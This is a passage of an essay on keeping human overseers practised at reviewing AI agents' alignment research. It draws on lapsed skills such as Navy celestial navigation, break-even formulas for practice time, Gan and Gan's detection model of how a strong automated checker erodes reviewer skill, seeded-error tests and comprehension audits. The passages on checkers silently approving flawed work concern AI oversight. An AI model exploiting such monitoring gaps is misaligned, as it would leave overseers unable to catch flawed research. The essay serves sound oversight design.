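The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and then brought it back without waiting for a disaster. By 1995, GPS satellites could locate a ship to within feet, and the Navy gradually stopped teaching officers to navigate by the sun and stars. The Naval Academy dropped the subject in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*, but midshipmen studied it only until 1998, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Training returned for ship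 navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, on orders from the head of the Navy.

HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that the new Academy course had only three hours of lectures and exercises. One person quoted in the article thought that learning to use a sextant properly at sea could take a year of classes. Nearly 600 midshipmen also saw some celestial navigation on summer training cruises, according to the U.S. Navy. This training may be enough to keep the knowledge from disappearing, but most of the graduates probably couldn't take over navigation if GPS failed the next day.

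Even a skilled celestial navigator can be several miles off, while GPS is accurate to within yards. Celestial navigation is therefore useful mainly as a backup, though it could also reveal a large GPS error. A navigator who trusts her own position to within five miles would notice a GPS position that was wrong by 30 miles but not one wrong by two. An overseer's rough replication of an AI result has similar limits. It could show that a claimed large improvement is really zero, but it couldn't distinguish a 15% improvement from a 17% one.

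The Navy's gap in celestial navigation training lasted only about ten years, so many older officers had learned the skill before it lapsed, and the methods they had learned still worked. A laboratory that stopped doing research by hand for ten years would find it much harder to start again, because most of the people who had done it might have left, and the methods they remembered would be out of date.

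People may also not know everything they get from a skill until they stop using it. With GPS, they may have lost more than the ability to find a position. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong study that uses virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. If they notice more without aids, navigating unaided would resemble debugging by hand, which engineers at Anthropic said taught them how the rest of a system worked.

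### Which cases people remember

Counting famous examples can't show how often a lapsed skill causes harm, because disasters are more likely to be remembered. Engineers still discuss Sleipner A decades later, but nobody writes an accident report about a harmless lapse. Suppose that 1,000 skills lapse and ten of the lapses end in disaster. If writers remember all ten disasters but only five of the harmless lapses, two thirds of the cases on their list will be disasters, although 99% of the lapses did no harm.

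Opponents of practice choose their examples just as selectively. They think of slide rules and assembly language because everyone knows that most people manage without them. Neither side lists skills whose loss did slow or scattered harm. If engineers who no longer estimate by hand miss slightly more errors than their predecessors did, each error will look like an individual mistake, and nobody will attribute it to the use of calculators.

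A good record can mislead for another reason. Norwegian Contractors had completed eleven similar platforms before Sleipner A, some of them much larger, and had never lost one. This did not prove that its method was safe. If each platform had had a 10% chance of sinking, the company would still have had a 31% chance of losing none of the eleven. Wackers therefore recommends that companies examine their successes closely and look for ways they have become vulnerable.

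An AI laboratory that has trained a few models using its agents' research without seeing anything go wrong has even less evidence than Norwegian Contractors had. A harmful flaw might also take longer to become apparent than a crack in an underwater wall.

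## How much slower research would be worth it

Alignment research meets few of the conditions that made it safe to give up slide rules and assembly language, but the delay from keeping people in practice could still outweigh the benefit. The length of that delay depends first on what limits the pace of the research.

### When practice slows research at all

Suppose AI agents work on a project for eight days and a reviewer then spends two days checking it. If she gives up a fifth of her time to practise research, the review takes two and a half days and the project takes 5% longer. If the agents become ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days, most of it review, and the same practice makes it 18% longer. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. Practice therefore delays projects by a larger percentage as AI gets faster, for as long as people still have to approve the work.

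Practice adds almost no delay when the work is already waiting for something else. If an experiment has to wait three weeks for processors, a reviewer can practise in the meantime.

AI companies seem to be short of both human attention and computing power. Code review already holds up development at Anthropic, and the company's *When AI builds itself* says people still have an advantage in choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

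METR (2026) guesses that Anthropic's researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of the company's research and development, because the work also depends on computing power. If the relationship follows a power law, losing a fifth of the researchers' time would slow the company's research by about 12%.

A researcher who works by hand one day out of five loses less than 20% of her output if that day's work produces something new. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical participant thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If AI doubles the value of her work, a day by hand produces half as much as a day with AI, so she loses 10% of her weekly output. In a March 2026 poll at Anthropic, research staff typically estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but if it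 were four, she would lose 15%. If she only rebuilds a result that the AI agents already have, she loses the full 20%.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much reviewing time a company should be willing to give up. Suppose that each reviewed item is worth *v*, that a share *e* of items contain an error, and that each missed error costs *L*. Reviewers catch a share *p*₀ of errors without practice and *p*₁ with it, and practice takes up a share *f* of their time. Practice pays if

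(1 − *f*)(*v* − *e*(1 − *p*₁)*L*) > *v* − *e*(1 − *p*₀)*L*

Suppose 100 reports are worth 1 each, 5 of them contain an error, and each missed error subtracts 10 from their total value. Reviewers who catch half of the errors miss 2.5 on average, so the reports are worth 75. If practice raises detection to 75%, the reports are worth 87.5, but the reviewers have time for fewer of them. The two effects cancel out when practice takes about 14% of the reviewers' time.

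These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much practice helps people detect errors in alignment research. The table therefore also shows a much smaller gain, from 50% to 55%.

| Cost of a missed error, if a report is worth 1 | Break-even practice time if detection rises to 75% | Break-even practice time if detection rises to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 3% |
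| 20 | 33% | 9% |

The smaller gain may be closer to the truth for overseers who already have years of research experience. If so, a day a week, or 20%, would be too much at any of these levels of harm. If the harm from a missed error is 10, a day a week is worth it only if it raises detection from 50% to more than 87.5%. If the harm is 20, detection has to rise above only 62.5%.

If the loss from a missed error is higher still, at 50, each report that an unpractised reviewer handles has an expected value of −0.25, so the company would do better to stop using such reports than to carry on without practice. The right comparison is then between practice and stopping. Reviewers who catch 75% of errors raise the expected value of each report to 0.375, so practice is better than stopping however much time it takes, as long as some reviewing gets done. If the loss is above 80, stopping is better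 even with practice.

A missed error does far more harm if the flawed method is used to train the next model than if it leads only to another experiment. A company could therefore justify much more practice for the people who approve methods for use in training than for other overseers.

The formula also assumes that nobody uses a report until someone has reviewed it. Some companies may let work through unreviewed when reviewers are busy, as often happens in open-source projects that receive large volumes of automated code. Practice then doesn't slow research, but it leaves more work unreviewed. It is still worthwhile if the reviewers catch more errors in total, which they do when (1 − *f*)*p*₁ is greater than *p*₀. If practice raises the share of errors they catch in the work they review from 50% to 75%, it is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 33% of their time, however harmful a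 missed error is. If the share rises only to 55%, the limit is 9%.

### How a better checker can weaken its reviewers

The break-even calculation treats detection rates as fixed. Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how a company's choices change those rates once it has an automated checker.

In their model, a reviewer sees only noisy evidence of whether a report contains an error. She flags the report if the evidence looks bad enough, and she sets that threshold by how many false alarms she will accept. *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well she can tell flawed reports from sound ones. It is the distance between the average flawed report and the average sound one, in standard deviations of the noise. If she accepts false alarms on 5% of sound reports, her threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound report. With a *d′* of 1.645,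 she catches half of the errors.

Evidence from independent sources adds up when *d′* is squared:

*d′*² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is what people can see without training in the task, which is 0.25 in Gan and Gan's illustration. If the reviewers' skill adds 2.46, they catch 50% of errors by themselves, and a checker that adds 6.25 raises this to 91.1%.

An extra unit of skill is worth much less when the checker is good. Without a checker, it would raise these reviewers' detection rate from 50% to 61%. It would raise the rate only from 91.1% to 93.5% with the checker that adds 6.25, and from 99.6% to 99.7% with one that adds 16.

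The company in the model decides how much practice and training to pay for. It loses 15% of its skill each period unless it replaces it. Its checker is out of action a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The company bears the full cost of every missed error, so it isn't being careless with other people's safety. Gan and Gan compare three such companies, each after a long period in which its checker has worked:

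| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 5 periods later | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The company with the best checker catches almost all errors until the checker fails. Its reviewers then catch 21.5%, not much more than the 12.6% that people untrained in the task would catch. The company starts rebuilding their skill immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

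Supporters of practice can cite this result to show that even a company that counts every loss may let its reviewers' skill decline until they are nearly useless as a backup. Opponents can reply that the company is right to do so, because over a long run that includes the failures it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest checker. But during the failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other company.

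All of these figures come from a simulation with invented parameters. The result also depends on whether people and the checker supply separate evidence, and whether one's evidence can replace the other's. An expert's knowledge may become more valuable when the checker points her to a strange result, and the checker adds less than the formula implies if it misses the same problems she does. Even within the model, the relationship can reverse when people accept very few false alarms and detection is low.

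In alignment research, a laboratory might discover that its checker has been approving a certain kind of flawed experiment, or agents might move on to methods that nobody has tested the checker on. The model covers such failures only after people have recognised them. Until then, reviewers would still be relying on the checker and could catch even fewer flaws.

### Holding skill in reserve

A company might plan to retrain its overseers only when it needs them. Gan and Gan show what this plan leaves out. Suppose the company needs a skill level of 1 to handle a failure, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training for the first four periods. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill is 0.90 in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have at least 1 throughout, it must start with

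1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

It needs about 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods to help, it would need about 2.09 times what the task requires. It needs less extra skill if trainees are already due to finish or outside experts can arrive sooner.

In alignment research, skills also go out of date as agents change their methods. Nobody has measured how fast this happens, so 1.372 illustrates the reasoning but is not a target.

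A company could also set a minimum skill level, such as requiring its reviewers to always be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker. In the illustration, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because companies using them keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors by about 15%. That increase is relative to the checking budget and its losses, so it does not mean that research would go 15% slower.

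Even with the floor, the best checker has the lowest combined cost per period. Its combined cost is 0.701 without the floor and 0.807 with it, compared with 1.203 for the middle checker. A laboratory that worries about losing skill therefore has no reason here to turn down a better checker. It can use part of what the checker saves to keep people in practice.

A company that bears only some of the harm from its mistakes has less reason to keep a reserve. In Gan and Gan's model, if the company with the middle checker bears all of the harm, its detection rate is 50% when the checker first fails. If the company bears 30% of the harm, the rate is 23%. The second assumption probably describes an AI laboratory better, because much of the damage from an unsafe model would fall on other people, and this is a reason for outsiders to set the floor.

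### Skill as a backup for AI

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. In the paper's basic model, involving a person who is less productive than the AI lowers output today but leaves her more skilled later, when she may have to take over.

Her extra skill is useful only when the AI fails, so it becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, she needs that skill a tenth as often. Greater future capability does not have this effect, because it does not change how often she has to take over. Gan and Gan get a different result because their reviewers add evidence even while the checker works. That fits an overseer's job better, provided that she forms her own opinion rather than going along with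 the checker.

Reliable AI also gives people fewer chances to practise. With the rates of learning and forgetting from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a person has to stay involved in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. A practice regime avoids this problem by switching the AI off on purpose.

The basic model favours giving the most practice to the least skilled people, because bringing them up to a useful level takes fewer resources. This fits the earlier suggestion that newcomers need more research by hand than experienced staff. When people can change employers, the pattern can reverse, since a company may offer skilled people a chance to improve in order to attract them. But if workers care little about such chances, the company invests less in practice, because people may take their skills elsewhere. When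 an overseer moves to a competitor, the company that trained her loses her skills, but the field still benefits.

A third approach scores jobs instead of calculating an optimum. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a set of tests for deciding whether to automate a role. They work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a bank. A role first has to promise a net benefit of at least 15% from automation. It then gets a score from 0 to 1 for the tacit knowledge that the company would lose:

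0.4 × (1 − *c*) + 0.3 × *r* + 0.3 × *h*

Here *c* is how much of the role's judgement the company can write down, *r* is how hard the lost knowledge would be to recover, and *h* is how much depends on the role. The company keeps people in roles that score 0.70 or above. In the paper's examples, the company automates entering invoices, which scores 0.00, and keeps people doing senior reviews of software architecture, which score 0.80.

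An overseer of alignment research would probably score high, but a small change in one estimate could reverse the result. If *c* is 0.2, *r* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.9, the score is 0.80. If someone decides that the company can write down half of the judgement, the score falls to 0.68 and the role passes this test. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by agreement among the bank's own experts and have not yet validated them against real outcomes. The method also covers only whether people keep a role, so a company cannot use it to work out how many hours they should practise.

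### Cheaper ways to catch errors

Before it gives up a day a week, a company should check whether another option would catch as many errors with less delay. The table uses Gan and Gan's formula to compare a few options for the company with the best checker. The last row assumes that the company keeps the weakest checker as a backup and that the two fail independently.

| What the company does | Errors caught when the main checker first fails | Main cost |
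|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 21.5% | None until the failure |
| Keeps enough skill to meet the 50% floor | At least 50% | About 15% more for practice, training and errors combined |
| Accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% | 50.6% | Four times as much sound work held up during the failure |
| Keeps a weaker backup checker | 53% | Buying and testing the backup |

Accepting more false alarms requires no new skills, and the company has to do it only during a failure. A laboratory could accept them for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as adopting a new training method, and let ordinary experiments continue.

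An AI is attractive as a second checker because it uses no human time. When Anthropic looked back at bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. If an AI caught a third of the mistakes that reviewers miss, the total share caught would rise from 50% to 67%, and practice may not raise it that much. But Anthropic's finding was about software bugs, and nobody knows whether an AI would catch as large a share of mistaken conclusions about alignment. Two checkers built from similar models might also miss the same mistakes.

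A second human reviewer would raise detection from 50% to 75% if each missed errors independently of the other. But reading every report twice would halve the number they could review. With the inputs used earlier, a second review is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed error is more than about 27 times the value of a report. It makes sense for a few important decisions.

A company can also delay the decision. OpenAI accepted a two-week delay in the summer of 2026, when it paused some training on its latest models while it strengthened its safeguards. Waiting helps only if something will change in the meantime that lets someone judge the result, such as the repair of a checker or the arrival of an expert.

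The company could restrict regular practice to a small group. If 200 overseers each practise one day a week, they use as much time as 40 full-time staff. Six people doing research by hand full-time would use 15% of that. They could review the highest-stakes decisions and talk regularly with the other overseers, which may be enough to keep the others' judgement up to date. But the group would lose a third of its members if two people resigned.

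Exercises can replace some real research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats expertise as a stock that people maintain by doing the work, and counts simulated practice as worth less than real work, by an amount that depends on how realistic it is. If an hour of exercises were worth half an hour of research, two hours of exercises would replace one hour of research. Exercises could still be the better use of time if they let an overseer see ten serious errors in a day that would otherwise take her a year to encounter.

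### Testing people with planted errors

Seeded-error tests are useful whichever of these options a company chooses, because without them it cannot tell whether practice or any other measure is working. For alignment research, Gan and Gan suggest planting errors such as test data that leaked into the training data, an unsuitable statistical test, or a plus sign that should be a minus. Reviewers would then look for the errors once with the automated checker and once without it, using new cases each time.

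Testing the checker alone on the same cases shows how well reviewers use it. Suppose reviewers score 2.71 (measured as *d′*²) without help and the checker scores 6.25 alone. Together they should reach about 8.96. If they reach only 6.5, the reviewers and the checker may be finding the same errors, or the reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they know better. If the checker scores worse on recent work than it used to, the company has found a failure that nobody had reported.

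The tests need many cases. With 100 flawed and 100 sound analyses, the typical sampling error in *d′*² is about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish a score of 2.71 from the 8.56 that reviewers would need to catch 90% of errors, but too large to detect the 0.37 that these reviewers would lose in one period without practice or training. If each analysis takes an hour to review, one round takes 200 hours, or ten hours each for 20 reviewers. Some of this time also serves as practice for reviewers who learn afterwards what they missed.

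A good score shows only that overseers can catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They could get very good at finding leaked data and still accept a false assumption that everyone in the field shares.

### Comprehension audits

The audits of understanding that Bodkin and colleagues propose take little staff time. The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend months inside it.

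1. The auditors choose a piece of work, either at random or because something suggests that people paid it little attention. It may be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models.
2. They study the code, results and records before they tell the team.
3. The team gets too little notice to catch up on work it never understood.
4. In a meeting of up to ninety minutes, team members explain what they did, why they did it and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
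5. The auditors grade the team as passing, passing with conditions or failing. A team can appeal to a review board.

Team members must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the industry can. If the team fails, the company must hold back any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

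The auditors don't have to examine everything. If a share *r* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure requires 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the time needed to set up access. If 200 overseers practised one day a week for the same three months, they would use about 20,800 hours. The 150 hours leave out the main use of time, studying work that people now accept without reading, which could take many hours if the audits succeed.

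Audits would not replace tests of whether overseers can find errors. The proposed grading rules do not count a mistake of scientific judgement as a failure of comprehension, so a team could explain an experiment perfectly, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still pass. The auditors also need to be experts, so audits move some of the need for practised researchers to another organisation. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI laboratory.

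Audits could also encourage overseers to practice, since one who has to explain a result without AI may rebuild part of it by hand.

### What delay costs

In the break-even calculation, a safety result is worth the same whenever it arrives, but a late result may be worth much less. Suppose a laboratory would need twelve months to solve a safety problem. If practice slows the work by 3%, the solution arrives about ten days late. A 14% slowdown delays it by two months, and a 33% slowdown by six. If another developer releases a dangerous model in month thirteen, a ten-day delay makes no difference, but after a two-month delay the solution comes too late.

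If competition makes timely reports worth twice as much and a missed error still counts as a loss of 10, then raising detection from 50% to 75% is worth giving up at most 7% of reviewing time, down from 14%. Careless competitors therefore weaken the case for practice, unless they would also copy a flawed method and spread the damage.

The problem is worse if practice slows only safety research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. Taking time from alignment overseers alone would widen that gap. The computing power they left idle would probably go to other work. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. A company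 could avoid widening the gap by also holding back its next model until the alignment reviewers had finished.

Missed errors cause delays too, for example when a company has to retrain a flawed model. If practice slows a year's work by ten days but removes a one-in-nine chance of a three-month setback, it saves as much time as it takes. A laboratory that adopts a practice regime only to avoid such setbacks should therefore keep it small unless its seeded-error tests show a large benefit.

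More staff could make up for the lost time. If reviewers spend 10% of their time practising, a company needs about 11% more of them to review as much as before. The field is small, so extra reviewers would be hard to find quickly, though a large company could move experienced people over from capabilities work. Companies already spend heavily on other safeguards. According to The Signal (2026), OpenAI's monitoring of its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

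A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove some of the competitive disadvantage of slower research. American airlines cannot gain an advantage by skipping practice, because the law requires every airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Reactor operators have a similar minimum. Bodkin and colleagues think that outside requirements on all competing laboratories would best protect their audits from commercial pressure. Such a rule would not cover developers in countries that did not adopt it.

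The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI so that alignment research can catch up. If all leading developers paused, overseers could practise alignment research without letting a competitor get ahead, although existing safety problems would still take longer to solve.
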